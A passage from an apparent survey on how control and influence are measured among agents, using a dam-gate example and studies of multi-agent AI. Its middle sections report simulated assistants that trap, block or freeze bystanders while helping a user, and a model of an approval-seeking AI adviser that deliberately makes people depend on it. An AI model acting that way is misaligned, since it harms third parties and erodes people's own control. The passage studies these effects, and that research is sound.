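Pauly uses the term "local dictator" for a player who alone determines what happens at one stage of a game. If players move one at a time, every stage has a local dictator, but the game as a whole may have no dictator. Suppose A can shut a gate or hand the decision to B, who then chooses between half open and fully open. A cannot choose half open, and B cannot choose anything if A shuts the gate, so neither has decisive control over the gate's final position. Looking only at who controls each step would miss that both agents can influence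 the final result.

To apply the exclusivity claim over time, we can define decisive control at a given stage as the ability to bring about any value that is still possible, whatever the others do from then on. The proof then works at every stage, so at most one agent has decisive control at each. If A has it today, she has a plan that guarantees the gate will end up open. As long as she follows that plan, she can still force the gate open tomorrow, so nobody else can have decisive control then. She can lose control only through her own moves, by using it up or giving it away.

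This is true only inside the model. If a real ruler seems to have decisive control but is then overthrown in a coup, the ruler never had it, and the model should have included the generals' option to rebel.

In a process without a fixed end, it is also possible that nothing is ever decided. In an example of Pauly's, a six-member legislature votes on a law that comes in two versions. Members 2, 3 and 4 form a committee that chooses by majority which version to propose, member 1 chairs the legislature and breaks ties, and a rejected law goes back to the committee. Members 1, 2 and 3 together can pass either version or block both forever, while the other three can guarantee nothing. The whole committee can keep any version except its own from passing, but it can't get its own version passed. Members 1, 4 and 5 can pass a law or block every law, but they can't choose the version. Who controls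 the legislation therefore depends on whether the outcome is which version passes or whether any law passes.

### Whether one agent's gain is another's loss

When one agent acquires decisive control over an outcome, every other agent loses any veto it had. An agent can make a smaller gain in control without any other individual losing control. For example, if a three-member board that decides whether to open a gate changes from majority rule to unanimity, each member gains a veto, but pairs of members lose the power to open the gate without the third.

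Guarantees describe the worst case, in which everyone else might do anything. Stavrianos, who worked under the mentorship of the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, studied a measure that takes the others' actual behaviour into account. An agent's POWER is the reward it could expect if it responded as well as possible to what the others are doing, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(i) = E[maxₐ fᵢ(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)].

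Here t is the agent's goal, a is its action, σ₋ᵢ is the other agents' strategies, and fᵢ is the agent's expected reward. The average is over the possible goals.

Stavrianos proved a theorem about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so that one player can do better only if others do worse. In such a game, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. It adds up to exactly c if the players are at a Nash equilibrium, and to more than c otherwise. (Because the players may not know each other's goals, the theorem uses a version of the equilibrium that allows for this uncertainty.)

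The proof compares each player's POWER with the reward the player's current strategy earns. The best possible response earns at least as much as the current strategy, and the current rewards add up to c, so the players' POWER must add up to at least c. Any excess is the total reward that players miss by not playing their best responses.

In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players, A and B, each choose heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the coins match and loses 1 to B if they differ. The game is equivalent to a dam board with two switches on which A wants the gate shut and B wants it open. Suppose both players choose heads 60 percent of the time.

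- A's best response is always to choose heads, which wins 60 percent of the time and loses 40 percent, so her POWER is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
- B's best response is always to choose tails, which also wins 60 percent of the time, so his POWER is 0.2 as well.

The total is 0.4, although the rewards in this game always add up to 0. With the players' current strategies, the coins match 52 percent of the time, so A earns 0.04 per round and B loses 0.04. A earns 0.16 less than it could by best responding to B's current strategy, and B earns 0.24 less than it could by best responding to A's. These shortfalls add up to the 0.4. In equilibrium, both choose heads half the time, neither can exploit the other, and each has a POWER of 0.

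If A alone improves her play by choosing heads half the time, B's POWER falls from 0.2 to 0, because he can no longer exploit her. Hers stays at 0.2, because it depends on B's strategy and not on her own. Better play therefore reduces opponents' POWER without increasing the player's own. Stavrianos suggested that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities available to them.

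Scarcity in this sense is different from concentration. When both players improve, the total falls from 0.4 to 0, but neither gains on the other. One player can get ahead only if the game changes. If A can look at B's coin before choosing, she always matches it, and her POWER rises from 0 to 1 while B's falls from 0 to −1. She then has the same advantage as the last mover on the switch board.

One reader of the post objected that the theorem formalises something obvious, since playing better in a constant-sum game leaves the other players less room to get what they want. Turner replied that it had not been obvious to him, because he had expected the players' POWER to always add up to a constant and at first didn't believe it could add up to more. He also valued the theorem because it uses the same notion of power as earlier results on single agents, which showed that optimal behaviour tends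 to seek power. The reader reread the proof, realised that several players can all have the power to exploit each other's mistakes, and became somewhat more enthusiastic.

Another reader objected that the total is highest when everybody plays badly, and proposed measuring each player's share of the total instead. Someone replied that shares always add up to the same number, so they would make power look like a fixed quantity even where it isn't. Shapley shares of influence have the same drawback.

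The larger limitation is that the theorem assumes total conflict. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. Stavrianos suspected that in such games the players' total POWER equals the sum of the most each could have separately. This is not always true. Suppose A and B each receive 1 if the gate opens, and it opens only if both vote to open it. If both do, each has a POWER of 1. If both vote against, neither can open the gate by changing her own vote, so each has a POWER of 0. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, but total POWER is 2 in the first and 0 in the second.

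Members of a real dam board would be somewhere between these extremes. They may disagree about how much water the farmers should get, but none of them wants the town to flood.

### How much control an outcome can carry

Information theory gives a more general limit, which doesn't depend on what the agents want. In *Empowerment* (2013), Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani define an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions, through the world, to its later sensor readings. This capacity is the most information those readings could carry about the actions.

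Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, extended the idea to two agents who act on the same environment. Engineers had already studied the equivalent problem of two transmitters that send to one receiver, which they call a multiple-access channel. If R is the resulting state of the environment, and A and B choose their actions independently, the rates at which their actions can convey information obey three limits:

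- A's rate is at most I(A; R | B).
- B's rate is at most I(B; R | A).
- The two rates together are at most I(A, B; R).

In these formulas, I stands for mutual information, and the vertical bar means that the other agent's action is already known. With two switches, each of the three limits can be as high as one bit. Either member can convey a full bit if the other leaves her switch alone, but together they can't convey more than one, because the gate has only two positions. They could take turns, with A steering the gate on even nights and B on odd nights, and each would average half a bit per night.

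Causal strengths have no such limit, and those of the two switches add up to two bits. Channel rates are limited because they measure how much each member can steer the gate while the other is also trying to steer it, so the members compete for control. First-order shares of the variance are limited in a similar way.

How strongly two agents compete depends on the outcome. Suppose A and B each vote, and the gate opens one notch for each vote to open it, so it can be shut, half open or fully open. When both votes are fair coin tosses, these positions have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the total capacity is 1.5 bits. If A uses her full bit, half a bit remains for B. If the dam instead has two gates and each agent works one, each has a full bit and they do not compete. Capdepuy and colleagues also found that on most channels, but not all, only one agent at a time can use its maximum rate.

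Agents can sometimes increase their joint capacity by coordinating. With the notched gate, A and B could choose their votes from a shared list that makes all three positions equally likely, which would raise their joint capacity from 1.5 bits to about 1.58. Capdepuy and colleagues computed the effect for a systematic sample of channels with two actions per agent and four outcomes, and found that coordination never more than doubled the capacity. They also proved that the agents gain nothing if we leave out the information they got from their shared source, so any extra control belongs to whoever writes the list.

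The model simplifies by assuming that both agents see the whole state of the environment, act only once and always start from the same situation. Capacity also describes many uses of a channel, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out. Half a bit per night describes a season of gate openings well, but it is of little use for describing the one night when the dam might burst.

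Two agents can also interfere with each other so that neither controls the outcome. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) models each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and treats everyone else's actions as interference, which reduces the agent's control over that state. On the board with two switches, A has one bit of empowerment if B never touches her switch. If B throws it at random on one night in ten and A can't see it, A's empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. If B throws it half the time, A has none. B gains no control by being unpredictable, and if A behaves the same way, neither can steer the gate.

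### Assistants that help one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI assistant that gives one person more control takes control away from others. The researchers simulated five-by-five grids, each containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walked toward goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. The researchers trained one version of the assistant to maximize the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and another to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. Neither version received any reward for helping or harming the bystander.

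Yang and colleagues measured the bystander's empowerment as how much information the bystander's actions carried about the state of the world three steps later. They counted a layout as disempowering if the bystander's empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximize the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
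|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystanders lost control in several ways. Some assistants pushed a box toward the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so repeatedly when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant planned for a bystander that moved at random, so it had less reason to stop the bystander.

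Most of these percentages are hard to interpret. The definition counts any decrease in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander might still show a decrease in about half the layouts. The baseline is an assistant that moves at random, which may itself get in the bystander's way. The 96 percent figure is much harder to explain by chance, and so is the difference between 96 and 27 percent for assistants with the same abilities.

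That difference is evidence that the user can gain empowerment without the bystander losing it. If every gain for the user were a loss for the bystander, an assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment would have harmed the bystander in nearly every layout. This kind of assistant harmed the bystander in a smaller share of layouts when it could move any box than when it could move only adjacent ones. Yang and colleagues think that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to choose one that harms somebody else. They also prove that a bystander loses empowerment overall if the assistant trades the bystander's empowerment for the user's often enough to outweigh any benefits the bystander gets elsewhere. This result follows almost directly from its assumptions and doesn't show how often real assistants would face such trade-offs.

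In further tests, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Across 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The simulated bystanders never learned to avoid the assistant, though people probably would.

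### Losing control without anyone gaining it

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people can lose control because of AI without any AI gaining it. Control is therefore not always zero-sum, because several parties can lose it together. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose achievement isn't a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On this account an agent needs four things:

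- It must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change.
- It needs a working control loop, which means that it can sense its surroundings, decide what to do and intervene.
- It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way.
- The goals of the parts it relies on must be sufficiently aligned with its own.

Any of these can fail without giving control to someone else. When a truck driver has a heart attack at the wheel, he loses control of the truck and no one else gains it. Chin and colleagues describe courts struggling with a flood of fake evidence generated by AI, and research journals struggling with fake submissions. The judges and editors become less able to do their work, but the systems that produced the material don't control the courts or the journals. Such losses don't require superintelligence, and Chin and colleagues think some are possible with existing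 AI.

Their definition also makes the exclusivity claim false. Two members of the unanimous board who both want the gate shut can each reliably get what they want, so both control the same outcome. Neither has decisive control, because neither could open the gate if she changed her mind. Chin and colleagues also point out that a delivery company can control whether its parcels arrive on time while its drivers control how they drive. This example is compatible with exclusivity because the two outcomes are different.

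The definition is harder to turn into a measurement than decisive control or POWER, because Chin and colleagues let the context determine what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". But it covers failures that a model of the gate alone would leave out. Suppose A alone decides the gate's position and the river gauge breaks. She can still put the gate in either position, so she still has decisive control of it. But she no longer knows which position will keep the valley dry, so she has lost control of the flooding, and nobody else has gained it.

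## Delegation, advice and agents made of other agents

Agents often affect an outcome through other agents. An executive gives orders, an adviser makes recommendations, and a company acts only when its members do. Several agents can then seem to hold the same influence, and which of them actually holds it depends on whether we look for the agent who starts it or the one who delivers it.

### The executive and the obedient subordinate

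Suppose A alone decides whether the dam gate opens, but a gatekeeper, D, turns the wheel. A's order is as likely to be "open" as "shut", and D always carries it out. If somebody made D do the opposite, the gate's position would change whatever A had ordered, so D is always pivotal, and the arrow from D to the gate has a causal strength of one bit. A has no direct arrow to the gate. But if A's order changed and D responded as usual, the gate's position would change too, so A originates the influence that D relays.

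Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, proposed a measure that separates the influence a cause adds from the influence it passes on. In their example, a late train holds up a second train, which then holds up a third. The second train's intrinsic contribution to the third's delay is only the time it adds to the delay it inherited.

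To calculate this for the gate, we give each agent a background variable, N, which covers everything about its action that the model's other variables don't explain. We then write the gate's position in terms of these background variables alone. D's contribution, for somebody who already knows a set T of them, is

ICC(D → G | T) = H(G | N_T) − H(G | N_D, N_T),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Because the result depends on what the person already knows, Janzing and colleagues average it in the same way as the Shapley value, which makes the contributions add up to the total uncertainty about the gate.

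If D always obeys, A contributes one bit and D contributes nothing. Suppose instead that D turns the wheel the wrong way at random on one night in ten. A's order then removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty for somebody who knows nothing else, and a full bit for somebody who already knows whether D slipped that night. A's contribution is the average of the two, 0.77 bits, which leaves 0.23 bits for D.

For the intervention that corresponds to this measure, Janzing and colleagues let D hear the order and respond normally, and change only the part of D's behaviour that the order doesn't explain. An ordinary intervention sets D's behaviour regardless of the order. Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with three authors who write a document in turn. Each contributes one section, but the last could have rewritten all three, while the first could only affect her own.

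The measure is therefore a poor guide to what an agent could do. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a driver who transports a bank's money. The driver could steal it, but nobody would list the driver among the main influences on the bank's revenue unless such thefts were reasonably common. A gatekeeper who might defy orders once in a lifetime, during a flood, would also score close to zero.

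Relays can also be hard to tell from bystanders. In the coin game from *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, the players only shout the result of a referee's coin toss. Their intrinsic contribution is zero whether the prize depends on the coin or on what they shout. In the first case they are bystanders, because making a player shout something else wouldn't change the prize. In the second they relay the coin's influence.

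Tracing influence to its origin can lead to something that isn't an agent, such as a coin. If A always opens the gate when the river gauge passes a certain mark, this method attributes the whole bit of influence to the river and none to A, even though A chose the rule. If the model leaves out the river, the method attributes the bit to A.

Records of past orders also can't always show how much A and D each contribute. If the records show no connection between A's orders and the gate, D might be ignoring A and tossing a coin, in which case A contributes nothing. But D might instead be tossing a coin in secret and reversing A's order whenever it lands tails, in which case A and D contribute half a bit each. The records would look the same in both cases. Janzing and colleagues compare the second case to encryption, because a coded message still depends on the original text even though nobody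 can see the connection without the key.

A subordinate may have unrelated reasons for doing what the executive ordered. *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (Blomberg 2024) discusses an athlete who hires a thug to maim her rival. In one version, the thug forgets the deal and maims the rival for insulting him in the street. The philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward holds that the athlete's motive still supplies the purpose of the attack, because the thug's promise was in force. Blomberg disagrees, because her motive doesn't help explain what he did. Whatever we conclude about blame, the athlete had no influence on this attack, because it would have happened without the deal. Similarly, if D opens the gate to water her own field and never reads A's order, A has no influence that night.

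### The official and the adviser

An adviser and an official form the same kind of chain, but here the one who acts last has the formal authority. Suppose the official, A, follows her adviser's recommendation on nine nights out of ten and her own plan on the rest. If the advice and her plans are independent and each is equally likely to favour either position, the adviser contributes 0.81 bits and A contributes 0.19.

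| Arrangement | Contribution of the first agent (bits) | Contribution of the second agent (bits) | Strength of the second agent's arrow to the gate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive, subordinate who always obeys | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Executive, subordinate who slips one night in ten | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Adviser, official who always follows advice | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adviser, official who follows it nine nights in ten | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1 |

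An order differs from advice in what happens to a person who disregards it, and this model leaves that out. A gatekeeper may lose her job for disobeying an order, but an official usually won't lose hers for ignoring her adviser.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how an adviser's influence can grow. The adviser is an AI system that can only talk, an arrangement that many writers have considered safe because people are free to ignore it. The model's main quantity is the compliance share, ε, which is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person acts as the message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. The compliance share then changes:

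ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is how much the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she still wants to go to the same places, but she follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone.

Oberman defines the person's power as what she can guarantee whatever the adviser says, holding ε fixed and assuming she makes her own plans without using the advice. Suppose one position of the gate is right each night, A knows which, and the adviser always recommends the other. At a compliance share of 0.9, A can guarantee the right position on only one night in ten. The gate still moves only when she signs the order, so a chart of who has authority over the dam would look the same as it did when she ignored the adviser.

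Oberman proves that, in general, the guarantee never rises as ε rises, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person could do unaided. The loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before. This limit is informative only when ε is less than 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.95 it stops being informative once compliance reaches 5 percent.

The guarantee measures A's exposure to the adviser, even though the adviser may never do any harm. If the adviser always recommended what A was going to do anyway, her guarantee would still fall as her compliance rose. Oberman defends this by appealing to the republican view of freedom, which holds that a person is unfree if she is subject to somebody else's arbitrary will, even if that person never exercises it. The model accounts for an adviser's helpfulness separately.

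An adviser that seeks approval can have a reason to make people depend on it. In the model, a message that builds reliance costs the adviser some approval now, c, because it is slightly less useful. But people who rely on the adviser rate it more highly, by α for each unit of ε. Building reliance pays if the adviser is patient enough, with γ above

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

In Oberman's numerical example, c = 0.1, α = 1, η = 0.01 and reliance never fades, so the threshold is about 0.91. At γ = 0.95, the best policy for the adviser is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until compliance reaches about 47 percent, and then stop. At γ = 0.99, the best policy is to build reliance for 229 rounds, until compliance reaches about 90 percent.

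A short session can remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance. If the adviser's influence resets after 15 rounds, a reliance-building message in the first round reduces its reward by 0.1 and adds back only 0.097 over the remaining 14, after discounting. In a session of 16 rounds the message adds back 0.102, so the adviser sends it. The two sessions differ little in practice, because only the first such message in the longer session yields a net gain, and compliance ends at 1 percent.

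Resets help a person less if she already trusts the adviser when she arrives. A cap on ε, enforced from outside the conversation, limits how much of her guarantee she can lose at any point. Neither measure undoes what the adviser has already steered her into. It achieves nothing to check before launch that no message shifts behaviour by more than the current ε, because every message passes automatically even as ε grows.

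Oberman's results are theorems about a simple model, and they don't show how fast real people come to rely on advice. The model assumes that reliance raises approval. It leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, such as a driver who guesses from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. It also leaves out loss of skill through disuse and changes in what people want, which could make the problem worse and are part of wider worries about gradual disempowerment by AI.

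### Influence that appears only in groups

A company usually has many members, and an individual member's influence may appear only when somebody else's action changes too. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, studied this problem in robots that move among pedestrians. Their measure compares the number of moves open to one agent, j, with the number that would be open if a group S had behaved as expected, which in their simulations means standing still:

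reduction = (moves open if S had stood still − moves actually open) / (moves open if S had stood still).

They use it to distinguish several types of influence.

- An agent has solo influence on j if its action alone reduces j's options.
- A group has coupled influence if no member's action alone makes a difference but their actions together do.
- An agent has mediated influence if its action makes no difference alone, but adds to the reduction once another group's actions are counted.

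For example, suppose a keeper can leave a gate shut, half open or fully open. A attaches a short chain that holds it shut, and B attaches a longer one that stops it at half open. Removing only A's chain raises the keeper's options from one to two, so A's reduction is 1/2. Removing only B's chain changes nothing. Removing both gives the keeper three options, so their joint reduction is 2/3. B therefore has mediated influence, which here means that A's chain hides the effect of B's, although A relays nothing for B. If both chains were short, removing only one would change nothing, and A and B would have coupled influence.

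George and colleagues also let one group mediate another's coupled influence. In their simulation of a robot crossing the paths of seven pedestrians, the robot had solo influence on three of them. It affected the other four only through coupled influence, because another pedestrian was blocking the same moves. A measure that considered one agent at a time would have missed the robot's effect on those four. However, the scores depend on the choice of expected behaviour, and standing still is not an obvious default for someone crossing a road.

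Votes can also have coupled influence. When the majority board votes 3–0 to open the gate, at least two members would have had to vote differently to keep it shut.

### Whether the company's decision excludes its members' decisions

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if a person's brain state is enough to cause an action, the mental state that depends on it contributes nothing to causing it. If this exclusion argument applies to companies, the members' votes are enough to cause the outcome, and the company's decision adds nothing. The argument also seems to work in reverse, so that if the company's decision makes the difference, its members' decisions don't.

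Christian List and Peter Menzies answered the exclusion argument in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009). On their account, a cause makes a difference if the effect occurs in the closest possible situations where the cause is present and doesn't occur in the closest ones where it is absent. We then have to check case by case whether exclusion holds.

In the 3–0 vote, the board's decision made a difference because the gate would have stayed shut if the board had decided against opening it. No single vote made a difference, and neither did the exact combination of votes, because in the closest alternatives one member switches sides and the gate still opens. The higher level therefore excludes the lower one, which is the opposite of what Kim's argument implies. In a 2–1 vote, the board's decision and each of the two winning votes make a difference, so neither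 level excludes the other.

List and Menzies' answer works only if causes are difference-makers. A critic may reply that a cause must physically bring about its effect, and that all that happened in the boardroom was three people voting. But causal influence also means difference-making when we ask how the gate would respond to a change. In this sense, the members still matter after a 3–0 vote, because any two of them have coupled influence. Adding the board's influence to its members' would count the same influence twice.

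### When a group counts as one agent

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit regard a group as an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate its actions, and a capacity to process both. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use a test based only on behaviour. A group is a collective agent if modelling it as one rational agent correctly predicts what it does, including after interventions.

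They start from a causal game, which is a causal model of several agents who each respond to the others in pursuit of a goal. They then look for a simpler model in which one agent replaces the group. If V stands for the variables in the detailed model and V* for those in the simple one, the two must satisfy

P[τ(V); y] = P*[V*; ω(y)].

Here y is an intervention on the detailed model, ω translates it into an intervention on the simple one, and τ summarises the detailed results. So changing the members' circumstances and then summarising what happens must give the same result as making the equivalent change to the group's circumstances. Anything counts as an agent if its supposed goal ranks all outcomes equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues also define a non-trivial agent, whose behaviour must vary with its circumstances.

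A group can pass this test even if no member has the group's goal. In a common machine learning design, one component, the actor, chooses actions that another, the critic, predicts will earn a high reward. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately. Neither has reward as its goal, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a one-step version, that the pair behaves like a single agent that maximizes it. Similarly, a manager who wants only to impress the company's forecaster, and a forecaster who wants only to be accurate, could together run a company that pursues profit.

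Agents that share a goal can still fail the test. Suppose two gatekeepers each receive 2 if both open their gates, 1 if both keep them shut, and nothing if only one opens. If both gates are shut, neither keeper gains by opening hers alone, so the gates can stay shut. A single agent in charge of both would open them. The keepers therefore fail the test if each makes the best response to what the other is doing, but pass if each chooses as though the other will adapt to her choice, so the result depends on how the members reason.

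Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members never change their policies in response to anything. The proof requires that the simple model keep all the information about what directly affects the group's behaviour, and that every change in the simple model correspond to some change in the detailed one.

Researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total to see how voting affects collective agency. The citizens disagreed about how much pollution they would accept, and each country set its pollution level by vote. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in each country's supposed goals. They compared the model's predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution would stay the same.

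| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves: payments encourage honest reports, and the country maximizes total welfare | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median: the median vote sets the level | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator: one randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Countries that used either of the first two rules behaved much like single agents. However, the percentages don't measure degrees of agency. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, each country provably behaves exactly like an agent, so the remaining error comes from the estimation. Estimation may also cause some of the error under median voting. The model also assumed that countries' goals had the same mathematical form as their citizens' goals, which might not be true of real countries.

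In each vote, the random dictator rule gives one randomly chosen citizen of each country complete control of that country's level. It was the only rule under which the country did not behave predictably as an agent. Concentrating influence in one member doesn't give a group stable goals if that member keeps changing.

### Where to draw the boundary

The proof that at most one agent has decisive control assumes that the agents don't overlap, but it doesn't specify how to divide people and organisations into agents. Merging agents can create a controller, as when A and B on the majority board count as one agent, and splitting an agent can remove one, but neither can produce two controllers at once.

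The executive and the gatekeeper raise the same problem, even though no agents are merged. A can put the gate in either position if D's obedience is a fixed part of the machinery, but if D is free to disobey, D has that power and A can't guarantee either position. Kenton and colleagues' test suggests treating D as an agent, because D would adapt if D learned that someone had reversed the wheel's gearing.

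Numerical shares also depend on where we draw the boundary. The methods for dividing credit between AI agents in *Agents that Matter* (2026) include the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value that respects a predefined grouping. If we group A and B on the majority board, C's share of the variance rises from 1/3 to 3/8, although all three members still vote independently and the gate is unchanged.

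The test for collective agency gives a reason to treat A and B as one agent only if a single set of goals predicts how the pair will respond to change. This rules out some boundaries but doesn't pick out a unique one, because a country can pass the test while its citizens are agents too. If a list includes both the country and its citizens, its agents overlap, so the exclusivity claim can fail for it. Past behaviour may not show whether a subordinate counts as a separate controller. The two models of the gatekeeper make the same predictions as long as D obeys, so only an order that D might refuse could distinguish them.

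## Testing for concentrated influence in groups of AI agents

Researchers can't tell from logs alone which agent in a group of AI agents has the most influence, just as they can't tell from the records of an obedient gatekeeper's work whether she or the executive controls the gate. To find out, they have to change one agent and run the group again. They can often do this because they can restart the same group from the same point hundreds of times, which they couldn't do with a board of directors.

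### A test protocol

Suppose a company uses ten AI agents to review proposed changes to its software, and each review ends in approval or rejection. The following steps measure how concentrated the influence over that decision is.

1. Fix the outcome, the list of agents and the period. Here the outcome is whether the group approves one particular change, and the period runs from the first message to the decision.
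2. Run the group many times without altering anything. Language models choose their words partly at random, so identical runs can end differently. This variation is the noise.
3. Alter one agent by replacing it with another model, silencing it or making its messages random.
4. Rerun the group as many times as before, and let the other agents respond to the alteration.
5. Compare the approval rates with and without the alteration, and check whether the difference is larger than noise would produce.
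6. Do the same for every agent, then for pairs and for larger sets that might act together.
7. Convert the effects into shares, and report the concentration index along with the raw effects.

The three alterations in step 3 test different things. Silencing A shows whether the group needs A. Random messages break the link between what A knows and what A tells the others, as the saboteur's random votes did in the measure of causal strength. If replacing A with a different model in the same position gives the same results, the influence comes from the position.

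Step 4 matters when agents copy each other, because freezing everyone else's messages would hide any influence that A has through its followers.

Random variation between runs can easily hide the effect of one agent. Suppose the group approves the change in 60 of 100 unaltered runs and in 40 of 100 runs with A silenced. The difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With ten runs of each kind, the standard error would be about 22 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance. Testing many agents also raises the risk of a false alarm. If none of the ten agents has any influence, a tester who uses the usual 5 percent threshold for each still has about a 40 percent chance of flagging at least one.

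Testing agents in pairs can reveal coupled influence. For example, if two reviewers both look for the same security flaw, it gets through only when both are silenced. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but 1,200 agents form 719,400, so in a large group the testers have to choose sets that are likely to have coupled influence, such as all agents that run on the same model or have the same instructions.

Message counts and network centrality are useful for deciding which sets of agents to test first, and they take much less work than the tests themselves. Centrality scores an agent by how many others it communicates with or how many chains of communication pass through it. Neither reliably measures influence. An agent can send half the messages in a group by posting progress reports that nobody acts on, while another blocks a change with a single message. It is also hard to tell from centrality whether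 an agent is the source of information or only relays it.

### What would refute each claim

To refute the claim that A has all the influence over approvals, testers need to find only one change to one or more of the other nine agents that moves the approval rate by more than noise. Finding no such change is weaker evidence for the claim, because they may have tried the wrong ones. Neither result refutes the general claim that one agent can have all the influence, since an engineer could always build a group that does whatever A tells it.

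If control means being pivotal, finding two agents that are each pivotal in the same run refutes the exclusivity claim. If control means decisive control, the claim follows from a proof, so no experiment can refute it. Testers who seem to have found two agents with decisive control have probably made a mistake, such as never having the two pursue opposite outcomes in the same run.

To test the claim that influence tends to concentrate in one agent, researchers need to start many groups with influence spread equally and measure it repeatedly as the groups run. They should also list beforehand the obstacles that could keep influence spread out. If concentration doesn't rise in groups without those obstacles, the claim fails for groups of that kind. Repeated runs also show whether the same agent gains the most influence each time. If a different agent does in every run, the group tends to produce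 a leader, but nothing about a particular agent makes it the leader.

### Which model's view a mixed group adopts

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, used a design close to this last one. They put 24 agents in a naming game, eight on each of three models from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard, and started with 20 copies of its model's label, a meaningless string of five letters. At each step, one randomly chosen agent said a label and another added it to its memory, dropping the oldest one. The groups converged on a single label without being instructed to agree.

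In all seven model families, with 108 trials each, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's won least often. For four families, the researchers ran groups of 12 stronger and 12 weaker agents, and the stronger model's label won between 67 and 83 percent of trials, against 50 percent by chance. The advantage seems to depend on a gap in capability. When three models of nearly the same size from different families played together, they won 39, 36 and 25 percent of trials, and Minegishi and colleagues did not conclude that any dominated.

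They explain the pattern with an equation from evolutionary game theory. If x_k is the share of the group's speech that uses label k, and w_k is the strength of the model that started with that label, then

dx_k/dτ = x_k (w_k x_k − Σ w_l x_l²),

where the sum runs over all the labels and τ counts how many times the agents' memories have turned over. The strengths they estimated for Google's Gemma 4 models were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, from largest to smallest. When all three labels are equally common, the largest model's label therefore grows at about 13 percent per turnover and the middle one's at 5 percent, while the smallest model's label shrinks at 18 percent.

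A label also spreads faster the more common it is. Once the middle model's label is about 8 percent more common than the largest model's, it grows faster, and chance can give it that lead early in the game. This fits the finding that the largest Gemma model's label won only 78 percent of trials.

A model's strength reflects how much it exaggerates the most common label in its memory. A strong model keeps repeating its own label after receiving several others, while a weak model starts to mix them in. Minegishi and colleagues conjecture that larger models exaggerate the most common label because they are better at picking up patterns from their context.

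Influence in this game became concentrated in a model type rather than in one agent, because eight identical agents shared the winning label from the start. The experiment did not test what would happen if one of them dropped out. The labels also had no meaning, so no agent could argue that its own was better.

Model size mattered less when agents gave reasons. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, tested seven open-weight models on 238,682 short texts. One agent, the judge, labelled a text (as sarcastic or literal, for example), then saw a different label and an explanation from a second agent, the peer, and labelled the text again. The researchers ran both rounds ten times per text to allow for noise, and scored the rise in the judge's probability of choosing the peer's label from 0 (no influence) to 1. When the peer agreed with the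 judge instead, almost no judges changed their labels, so being asked again does not explain the shifts.

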